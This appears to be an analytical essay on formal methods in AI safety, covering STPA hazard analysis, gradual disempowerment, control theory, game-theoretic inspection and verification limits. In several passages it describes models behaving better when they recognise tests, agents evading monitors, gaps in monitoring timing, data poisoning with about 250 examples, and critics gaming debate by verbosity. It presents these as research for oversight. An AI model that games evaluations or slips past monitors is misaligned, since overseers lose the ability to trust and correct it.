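The analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes the people concerned won't accept, such as serious harm to the public. They then list hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. One hazard is that customers have access to a model whose dangerous abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. Although the developer can't control whether criminals become customers, it can control what the model would do for them.

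The next step is to draw the control structure. A release committee can approve, hold, restrict or withdraw a model. The product team carries out these decisions and sets the terms of access. An evaluation team tests the model and reports to the committee, which also hears about incidents after release.

In the third step, the analysts go through every control action and ask when it would be unsafe. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, list four kinds of unsafe control action. For the decision to hold a release, they might look like this:

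| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The committee doesn't hold a model that its safeguards can't handle |
| Given when it does harm | The committee holds an update that would repair a dangerous fault in the released model |
| Given at the wrong time | The committee orders the hold after customers have downloaded the model |
| Kept up for the wrong length of time | The committee lifts the hold before anyone has retested the repaired model |

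The last step is to find scenarios that would lead to each unsafe action. For the first row, suppose the evaluation team finds that the model completes a dangerous task in 4% of attempts. The committee's limit is 5%, so it approves the release. But the product team lets customers try as often as they like. If the attempts are independent, a customer who tries 50 times has an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once.

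The measurement was accurate, the committee followed its rule, and the product team broke no rules. The committee's process model was wrong because it treated the success rate per attempt as the risk per customer, and no report from the product team corrected it. In other scenarios for the same row, the developer trains the model further after the tests, or the model recognises the tests and behaves better in them.

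Each scenario leads to a requirement. Here, the evaluation team should allow as many attempts as customers will get, and the product team shouldn't raise that number without a new evaluation.

### What analysts have found in AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators. Rismani did the analyses using interviews, meetings with developers and published research, and the co-authors reviewed them. The sepsis system could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a death if a doctor trusted it too much or misread its alarm. The control structure also depended on hospital policy. The system only advises doctors if they may ignore it, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it.

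Barrett and colleagues wrote a list of prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes of lost control. They expect actions with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to prevent, because AI systems can act much faster than the people supervising them. The list covers people controlling a process that contains AI, but not groups of AI agents, systems that modify their own training or cases where nobody is in charge.

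In a more detailed study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI company whose programmers use an AI coding agent. They reconstructed the company's controls from public safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They used STPA and two other methods, one that checks written plans for missing controllers and one that examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine.

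The published plans name nobody responsible for maintaining the rules on access, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, or pausing or restricting a model. They do name someone who may expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody who may reduce it. Companies may have such people without saying so, but outsiders can't check.

STPA showed that an order to shut down an agent could come too late even if everyone follows the procedure. The public sources mention 30 minutes for reviewing an agent's activity. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

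The third method showed how safeguards might weaken together. The same policies govern the programmers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring. Over several months, people may grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change is reasonable, but all of them reduce safety. For example, if four independent safeguards each miss 10% of problems, one problem in 10,000 gets past them all. If each comes to miss 30%, 81 in 10,000 do, and more would if the safeguards tended to miss the same problems.

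The agent's work can also become the standard for judging its later work. As it writes more of the company's code, tests and documentation, any systematic bias in its work enters the material reviewers use to decide what looks normal.

Carlucci and colleagues didn't confirm that any of this happens at a real company. Public documents describe how people are supposed to work, which may differ from what they do. The third method also assumes that everyone, including the agent, is trying to do the job, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

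### How much depends on the analyst?

Testing the model alone wouldn't have found these problems, because they are in the organisation. But an experienced manager might have found some of them without STPA, and neither Carlucci's nor Barrett's group compared STPA with a manager's own judgement. According to Leveson and Thomas, in comparisons in other fields STPA always found every scenario the older methods did, and more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, and they support this strong claim mainly by citing presentations at MIT's workshops on STAMP and STPA.

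Different analysts may also get different results. Carlucci and colleagues expect this, because analysts have to decide where the system ends and who counts as a controller, but they didn't measure it. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several people do the analysis and comparing their lists.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compares how language models from five companies carried out standard STPA on the same three hardware systems. Their thoroughness differed by a factor of more than three. Repeated runs of the same model usually gave similar numbers of unsafe control actions, so chance explains little of the difference. We can't infer from this how much human analysts would differ, but it is a reason not to rely on one model's analysis.

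In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the software used for the analysis and linked all 156 unsafe control actions to hazards. The software guarantees these links by creating an entry for each controller, action and way the action could be unsafe. A complete table therefore shows that the analyst covered everything on the map, but the map may still be missing a controller.

STPA can also go wrong in practice. The presentation *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes a project that wasn't producing the expected results. An audit found clear gaps in how the team had applied STPA. The audit happened partly by luck, because an influential person in the organisation knew the method. The auditors could check the work against an industry standard published in 2025.

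### Gradual disempowerment

Control can also weaken across a whole society without any part failing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. All three serve people partly because they depend on people to run them. As AI comes to do that work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears.

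| | Why it responds to people now | What AI changes | How the change continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want | Less income goes to workers, so their wants matter less to companies | Companies that automate outcompete the others and invest the profits in more AI |
| Culture | People create ideas and choose which to pass on | AI systems produce more of the culture and keep people company | People and new AI systems learn from AI-made culture, so it shapes what comes next |
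| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate | AI companies pay more of the taxes, and AI does more of the work | A government that needs its citizens less has less reason to protect their influence |

Aligning each AI system with its operator wouldn't stop these loops. A company's AI may cut costs and a ministry's AI may process claims exactly as intended, but the company's managers still have a reason to replace their staff, because their competitors are doing so. An aligned assistant could warn them where this leads, but if only one company acted on the warning, it would lose business, much like a developer that slows down alone in a race. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* therefore divides the problem into two phases. If people get through the first, they still have to find a stable way to stay in control of a world where AI is better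 than they are at almost everything.

The loops can also strengthen one another. Rich AI companies can pay for lobbying and media, a government that depends on their taxes may hesitate to regulate them, and people who are used to taking advice from AI may not object when it replaces officials.

An invented extension of the misbehaviour example from the first section shows why these connections matter. Let *x* be the share of their original influence that people have lost, and suppose it is the same in all three systems. In each period, people lose another 0.02. They also recover some of what they had lost, for instance by finding new jobs or passing new laws, so that only 0.8 of the old loss remains. Finally, the loss in each system adds *c* times its size to the loss in each of the other two:

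next *x* = 0.02 + (0.8 + 2*c*) × present *x*

The multiplier in brackets corresponds to *g* in that example. Without connections (*c* = 0) it is 0.8, and the loss settles at 10%. With *c* = 0.15 it is 1.1, and people eventually lose all their influence. Each loop would be stable by itself, so someone who studied only the economy, only culture or only the state would miss the danger of total loss.

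Repairing one system may not be enough either. If *c* is 0.15 and a reform lowers the economy's own carry-over from 0.8 to 0.5, the losses still eventually grow by about 3% per period. Lowering each system's own carry-over to 0.65 would stop the growth, although people would still lose 40% of their influence.

### Ownership, votes and laws

Some critics reply that people don't need to work to keep their influence. Retired people live on savings, investments and pensions, and everyone could do the same if the law protected their property. Voters could also elect governments that tax AI companies or restrict what AI may do.

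Defenders of the argument reply that property and voting rights protect people only while courts, police and officials enforce them, and AI may do that work too. Corporations and bureaucracies already ignore many people's interests, but they need people to run them, which gives those people some bargaining power. Retired people also depend on a state that still needs its citizens.

The disagreement is largely about whether these counterweights would weaken as people lose influence. If, in the case with a multiplier of 1.1, laws and property rights undo a further 0.15 of the existing loss in each period, the multiplier falls to 0.95 and the loss settles at 40%. If this protection instead shrinks in proportion to people's remaining influence, it undoes only 0.15 × (1 − *x*) of the loss, which keeps growing until people have no influence left after 36 periods. After ten periods the loss is 16%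 in the first case and 17% in the second, so it would be hard to tell from the early figures which kind of protection a society has.

Critics also point out that some of this loss of control would be a shift of power between people, since the owners of AI companies might keep or increase their influence. That is a fair correction to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but everyone else would still lose power. The owners might later face the same pressure to hand decisions over to AI.

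A more basic weakness is that the argument gives no rates or thresholds. The equation above leads to a modest or total loss depending on numbers that nobody has measured, and the verbal argument is consistent with both. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people might keep enough of the work that governments and companies would still need them. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that they describe a mechanism and call for more data collection, but until someone has the data, their argument is more useful for deciding what to monitor than for predicting what will happen.

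### Attempts at equations

Attempts to make the argument more formal have covered only parts of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the economic part as a flowchart, in which widespread use of AI displaces workers until they can't afford basic needs. The flowchart shows the order of events but not their speed. It runs in one direction and leaves out culture and the state. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* models people and an AI system that keep repeating their beliefs to one another. It has equations and a threshold, but covers only part of the cultural loop.

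A closer match for the political part comes from research that isn't about AI. *Near critical interior dynamics in a model of state society interaction* (2026) studies the balance of power between a state and its society as a competitive dynamical system, similar to ecologists' models of two competing species. It builds on the idea of a "narrow corridor" in which neither side overwhelms the other. In the standard equations for two competitors, with *S* for the state's power and *P* for the people's,

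d*S*/d*t* = *S*(1 − *S* − *aP*)

d*P*/d*t* = *P*(1 − *P* − *bS*)

Here *a* measures how strongly society restrains the state, and *b* measures how strongly the state restrains society. Both sides keep some power in the long run if *a* and *b* are below 1. If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, each side's power settles at 0.53. If *b* rises to 0.95, society's power drops to 0.34 and the state's rises to 0.69. At *b* = 1, society's power falls to zero.

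One could represent a government that needs its citizens less by increasing *b* or decreasing *a* as AI takes over more of the state's work. The model would then have a threshold near which a small change in dependence would cause a large change in power. To apply the model to gradual disempowerment, researchers would have to find a way to measure *a* and *b* and add equations for the economy and culture.

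## Arguments for and against using such models in alignment research

Supporters of mathematical models in alignment research value the thresholds they produce, such as the one in the equations for a state and its society. Critics doubt that a threshold is much use if nobody can measure the parameters. Both sides can find good examples in the nine cases.

### What equations add to words

Writing down a model commits its author to assumptions that other people can challenge. Carey, Neth, and Garber and colleagues each changed an assumption of the off-switch theorem and worked out exactly what followed. An essay claiming that uncertain machines will defer to people would have been harder to refute, because its author could have reinterpreted the claim when challenged.

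But equations can also make an assumption easy to miss. EleutherAI's forecast depends heavily on counting all of today's misbehaviour as self-propagating. In the equations, this assumption appears only as the starting value of one variable, so readers have to know to question that value.

Equations also reveal thresholds that verbal reasoning tends to miss. Few people would guess that three feedback loops that would each settle on their own can run away when they are weakly connected. But a threshold may come from the form of the equations rather than from the world. The number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win differs almost twentyfold between two reasonable rules for how training reinforces rare behaviour. The evolutionary race model predicted a sharp drop in unsafe choices that didn't appear when people played the game. A threshold is more trustworthy if it still appears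 when the equations are changed.

A model can also help researchers decide what to measure, even if its forecasts are inaccurate. The misbehaviour example from the first section gives a company a reason to compare two versions, and the equation only has to be roughly right. This helps only if someone can measure the quantity, which is hard for reward-seeking.

### Guarantees and their conditions

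A theorem covers every case that meets its conditions, including cases nobody thought to test. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Cai and colleagues describe training methods that replace scores with a game between two policies, or ways of answering, each optimized to be preferred to the other. At equilibrium, people don't prefer any alternative policy more than half the time. In this example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time.

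The equilibrium policy is guaranteed to have no alternative that raters prefer to it more than half the time, so developers don't need to test each alternative to know this. But the guarantee concerns only what raters prefer. If raters reward false claims, as the simulated users did in Williams and colleagues' experiment, the equilibrium policy may be one that lies. Developers usually also penalise a policy for moving far from the original model, and with that penalty the limit of one half no longer holds exactly. Some of the algorithms guarantee only that the average of all the versions produced during training approaches the equilibrium, while a company normally releases the last version.

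Cai and colleagues identify several gaps in this research. Developers can train a model to treat groups fairly by penalizing unfairness, which typically guarantees little, or by imposing strict limits, which can make the model less useful or its training unstable. When a model keeps learning after release, new training can overwrite its aligned behaviour, and most remedies are designed to preserve everything it has learned rather than prioritize what matters for safety. Simulated societies of AI agents produce rich behaviour but reveal little about the mechanisms behind it, so they are a poor way to check equations that describe mechanisms.

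Engineers write down the conditions under which a guarantee holds. Bajcsy and Fisac explain that an operational design domain specifies the circumstances in which a system should be safe. For aircraft collision avoidance, it includes limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. Alignment theorems could come with a similar list of conditions. For the off-switch theorem, the first would be that the machine's goal is the person's payoff.

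### Control theory at every layer

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment research should borrow far more from control engineering. Many findings concern particular AI models and are hard to generalise or compare. Researchers also lack a shared map of where each safety measure acts and how the measures affect one another. Perrier proposes formal control theory for the first problem and an "Alignment Control Stack" for the second. The stack divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers:

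| Layer | What it covers | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Chips, networks and storage | Regulating the chips' voltage and speed |
| 2. System software | Operating systems and similar programs | A sandbox that restricts access to files and networks |
| 3. AI framework | Software for building and running models | A cap on the size of each training update |
| 4. Model architecture | The structure of the neural network | Removing less important connections |
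| 5. Training process | Data, objectives and learning algorithms | Filtering the training data |
| 6. Behavioural output | What the trained model does | Passing uncertain cases to a person |
| 7. Interpretability | The model's internal workings | Altering a component linked to unwanted behaviour |
| 8. Preference and reward | Consistency with human values | Training on human feedback |
| 9. Multi-agent and social | Interactions among AI systems and people | Incentives for cooperation |
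| 10. Societal impact | Effects on the economy and society | Laws and independent audits |

The layers affect one another in both directions. Poor training data in layer 5 can defeat a good output filter in layer 6, and harm that regulators discover in layer 10 may require a change to the data. Interactions between separate AI systems also link their stacks, and Perrier would analyse these interactions with game theory.

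The stack is a useful checklist, but AI agents make the order of its layers less clear. A coding agent's output belongs to layer 6, yet the agent may also write its own sandbox (layer 2) and the training data for its successor (layer 5). A systems-theoretic map would show these connections between layers as arrows.

Perrier illustrates the control theory with a model of layers 5 and 6. A simplified version has a single weight, one of the numbers that training adjusts. Let *x* be its distance from the best value and *u* the correction made at each step:

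next *x* = *x* − *u* + noise

If the engineer wants to minimise the long-run average of *x*² + *u*², the best rule is *u* = 0.618*x*. Apart from noise, a distance of 1 then shrinks to 0.38, 0.15 and 0.06 over three steps. The rule also tolerates some error in the model, since the weight still settles if corrections are up to about 3.2 times as strong as the engineer thinks. At three times, the weight overshoots at every step but settles, while at four times the distance grows by 47% per step.

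This kind of margin is one of the best reasons to borrow from control theory, because it shows how wrong a model can be before the guarantee fails. But the example assumes what developers most need to know. In Perrier's version, the controller estimates the weights from noisy outputs, although developers can simply read the weights. What they don't know is which weights would be best and how behaviour depends on them, and the example takes both as given. (The printed rule also steers the weights towards zero, whatever the target. Measuring them from their best values would fix this.)

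Perrier replies to such complaints that stochastic and robust control were designed for uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still provide safety bounds. That works when engineers can bound the models' error, as with the factor of 3.2, but nobody yet has such an error bound for a large language model.

### Deciding where to inspect

A more modest proposal applies game theory to the people who check AI systems. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) recommends Stackelberg security games, a kind of leader–follower game in which a defender with limited resources commits to an inspection policy and an attacker then picks a target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to plan patrols. Kim and colleagues would use them to audit training data, assign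 reviewers to different kinds of task and decide which AI model should do which job.

Suppose reviewers can check either coding or medical uses of an AI system each day, but not both. An unchecked failure does 2 units of harm in coding and 8 in medicine, and a check prevents all harm. The table shows the average harm from an attack on each target:

| Inspection policy | Attack on coding | Attack on medicine |
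|---|---|---|
| Always check medicine | 2.0 | 0 |
| Check medicine on a random 80% of days | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Check medicine on a random 50% of days | 1.0 | 4.0 |

An attacker who knows the policy picks the worse column, so the 80% policy is best. Without the calculation, a manager might well have chosen one of the other policies.

The best policy depends on the attacker and the payoffs. If failures are accidents that occur equally often in both fields, always checking medicine results in an average harm of 1, compared with 1.6 under the 80% policy. Kim and colleagues suggest treating accidents as an opponent too, which is cautious but wastes some of the reviewers' effort. If a medical failure actually causes 16 units of harm, the 80% policy allows 3.2 units, while the best policy would allow 1.8.

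Kim and colleagues acknowledge that payoffs are hard to estimate. For training data, auditors would need to know how much each example contributes to misalignment. Attackers may also need very few examples. Kim and colleagues cite attacks on models' initial training that succeeded with about 250 poisoned examples, however large the dataset. If 250 poisoned examples are hidden among a million and auditors check a random 1%, they have a 92% chance of seeing at least one. Random audits can therefore deter an attacker who fears being traced, but they can't clean the data, because about 99% of the poisoned examples would remain.

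### Numbers nobody has measured

Missing measurements weaken most of the nine cases. Defenders can reply that a model with uncertain numbers still shows which of those numbers matter. EleutherAI's results, for instance, are a good reason to study self-propagation first, though they do little to support the forecast.

Researchers can sometimes measure payoffs instead of guessing them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) starts with a population of agents based on the language model Kimi-K2, divided equally among three types with different objectives. The agents play games in which players can read one another's programs. Each type's average payoff against each of the others then goes into the replicator equation, which shows which types would survive. These measurements cover only one language model and the games it played.

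### Checking a sweeping theorem

Critics also object that a model's results only reflect its authors' assumptions, as was largely true of Eicher's simulation. In a sense this is true of every valid proof, since the conclusion follows from the premises. A theorem is still informative if its conclusion is surprising, as with the proof that a judge who sees one path through a debate can settle enormous questions. Readers therefore have to check how obvious the conclusion is from the premises, and whether the premises fit AI.

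*The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) sets out seven laws for "strategic replicators", which pursue goals and decide how many copies of themselves to run. According to one law, the "Alignment Impossibility" theorem, systems that can modify themselves without restriction can't stay stably aligned.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can change in only one direction as a system moves, like the energy of a ball rolling to rest in a bowl. Vallier's function is a weighted sum of average returns on computing power at several levels, such as AI systems, their goals and the rules that govern them. The sum never falls if a number measuring how strongly the levels disturb one another stays below 1. The theorem then assumes full reachability, the ability to get from any state to any other through a finite series of modifications. A system with this ability can push the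 number to 1 or above, and the proof of stability fails.

The theorem's premise is very close to its conclusion, because a system that can reach every state can reach the bad ones. Real AI systems are limited by hardware, budgets, access rights and people, so what matters is whether those limits are tight enough to keep the systems out of bad states. The theorem doesn't address that. It also doesn't show whether a system that can reach a bad state will do so.

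A system can also remain stable when a proof of its stability no longer applies. The number in Vallier's theorem is calculated from upper limits on how strongly the levels disturb one another, and the actual disturbances may be smaller. In one of the paper's examples, which has two levels, the number is 0.164, so the influences between levels would have to be about six times as strong for it to reach 1. Even then, the endless cycling Vallier describes also requires three types to beat one another in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

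The meaning of "alignment" in each model also needs checking. Vallier's Lyapunov function measures returns on computing power, so a population of AI systems could be stable and do nothing for people. *Interactive Alignment* (2026), which also uses replicator dynamics, requires a stable population in which people receive a positive amount of output. That is closer to what people want, but even a thousandth of the output would meet this requirement. Given the same facts, a population could therefore count as aligned under one paper's definition and not under the other's.

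Another of Vallier's theorems states that developers can't preserve alignment by giving AI systems good personalities. It assumes that aligned systems earn less than unaligned ones and that selection depends only on earnings. Under the replicator equation, the aligned systems then disappear, as would any type that earns less. If customers and regulators reward obedient systems, as Boudry argues, the same equation predicts that the unaligned ones disappear. Vallier accepts that institutions could make alignment profitable, so the practical disagreement is about which type earns more, which only evidence can settle.

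A definition can also be much broader than the problem it is meant to capture. Vallier proves that no voting rule meeting four ordinary conditions is immune to AI systems that create copies of themselves to gain votes. The worry is reasonable, since under majority voting 41 voters could beat 59 by adding 19 copies. But Vallier defines immunity to mean that nobody can ever get a better result by adding one or more ballots. A rule therefore fails even if the only person who gains is an honest newcomer casting a single vote.

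Exact figures can make such arguments seem more reliable than they are. In another example, Vallier calculates that human control of AI governance would last about 450,000 times as long as AI control. The ratio is e^((2.5 − 1.2)/*σ*), where 2.5 and 1.2 are the assumed difficulties of leaving human control and AI control, and *σ* is the assumed amount of random disturbance, set at 0.1. With *σ* = 0.2 the ratio is about 670, and with *σ* = 0.5 it is about 13. Vallier presents these numbers as an illustration, but a reader who remembers only the 450,000 will miss how heavily it depends on the choice of *σ*.

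Even a complete computer check of a proof can establish only that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that the premises describe AI. Vallier reports that a proof checker fully verified only two of the seven laws, while the others, including the impossibility theorem, rely on standard results that the checker took as given.

### Players and states that don't fit

Game theory often assumes that players know their payoffs and choose consistently, but language models don't always do this. Cai and colleagues review experiments in which models' choices in simple games changed with the position of the options, the story around the payoffs and the format of the prompt. A payoff table can't represent these effects because it is the same in every version. Payoffs may also change, as Carroll and colleagues showed for people whose preferences change under a system's influence.

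Several of the models in the nine cases, including the replicator equation and the safety filter, don't need rational players, but they have other drawbacks. The replicator equation leaves out planning, and a safety filter may have to be very restrictive.

Control theory has a related difficulty, because nobody agrees on what the state of a language model should be. Perrier reports an objection from complexity science that analysing the parts of an AI system will miss its most important behaviour, which emerges from interactions. Perrier answers that engineers already steer systems with emergent behaviour, such as swarms of robots. But the designers of a swarm usually know what each robot senses and does. Bajcsy and Fisac, who favour control theory, concede that their field has so far relied on hand-made descriptions and rigid models of people. They hope representations learned by AI systems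 will work better. Early results are mixed, since ReGuard's monitor missed many of the actions that led to failure.

More hopefully, a few large-scale quantities may govern training, much as physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each molecule. Some of the best evidence is that Beam's researchers successfully predicted many training runs using a constant fitted to one. But averages can hide serious exceptions, such as the small minority of users harmed by the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

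### What a proof about software can cover

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a precise specification in every case its model covers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that it provides a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, but that the methods available then couldn't give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier AI systems. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds that such guarantees are only as good as the model they rely on.

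*Containment Verification* (2026) avoids part of the difficulty by proving limits on what an AI system can do, whatever its goals. For example, one could prove that an agent never sends an email without approval. The method can't prove that the email is honest, because that depends on what the text means. The proof also applies only to a mathematical description of the software, not to the running program.

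A proof can succeed because the specification is vacuous. For example, the rule "every email to an outside address has approval" is trivially true in a model with no outside addresses. *Containment Verification* acknowledges that its checks would miss this kind of fault and proposes an additional check.

Some limits are more fundamental. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeepers that decide which programs AI agents may run. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about verification in general. It argues that any fixed formal system has a limited capacity for description, and that some individual cases contain more information than the system can handle, even with more computing power.

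The word "every" in the first title matters because a developer doesn't have to certify every safe program and can refuse to run the ones that the rules don't cover. A gatekeeper that approves only programs without network access rejects many harmless ones, but may still approve enough to be useful. These theorems therefore rule out a perfect gatekeeper but allow a strict one. Developers can measure how much useful work a strict gatekeeper would block.

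*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues for verification on practical grounds. Proofs can eliminate whole classes of vulnerability in particular components, such as the controls on what an agent may read or write, though they can't remove every risk. Verification used to be extremely slow, and few engineers could use the tools, but AI coding agents may greatly reduce the effort. Engineers might verify a component like Carey's small shutdown module, which is separate from the rest of the machine, but they would still have to prevent the machine from working around it.

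### Time taken from experiments

Perrier notes that many practitioners would rather learn from experiments, human feedback and gradual deployment than from formal analysis. Some of the nine cases support this preference. Kenton and colleagues discovered by training critics that they learned to win by writing at length, which no theorem about debate had predicted. The best evidence that a model became more sensitive to its grader came from Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3, which didn't depend on any equation for how traits spread.

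Perrier replies that experiments need a framework to show when and how to adapt. The cases support a weaker claim, that a model can suggest an experiment nobody would otherwise have thought of. *Physics of RL* suggests varying the number of training environments while keeping total compute fixed, and without the equations the reason for doing so would be hard to see. Toy models also need little computing power, so they compete with experiments mainly for researchers' time. The objection is stronger against a long programme of theorems about ideal agents that never leads to a test.

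### Questions to ask about any such model

- What counts as "aligned" or "safe"? Try to think of a bad outcome that meets the definition.
- Which assumption would bring down the conclusion if you removed it, and does it hold for any system that exists?
- Is the conclusion that something will happen, that it can happen, or only that one proof of safety fails?
- Who measured each number, and in what setting? How far would the least certain one have to move to reverse the result?
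- Would a different but equally reasonable equation give the same answer?
- What could people or AI systems do that the model leaves out, such as inventing a strategy, retraining a faulty system or signing an agreement?
- How long would the predicted change take in months or years, not in rounds or generations?
- What observation would count against the model, and has anyone looked for it?
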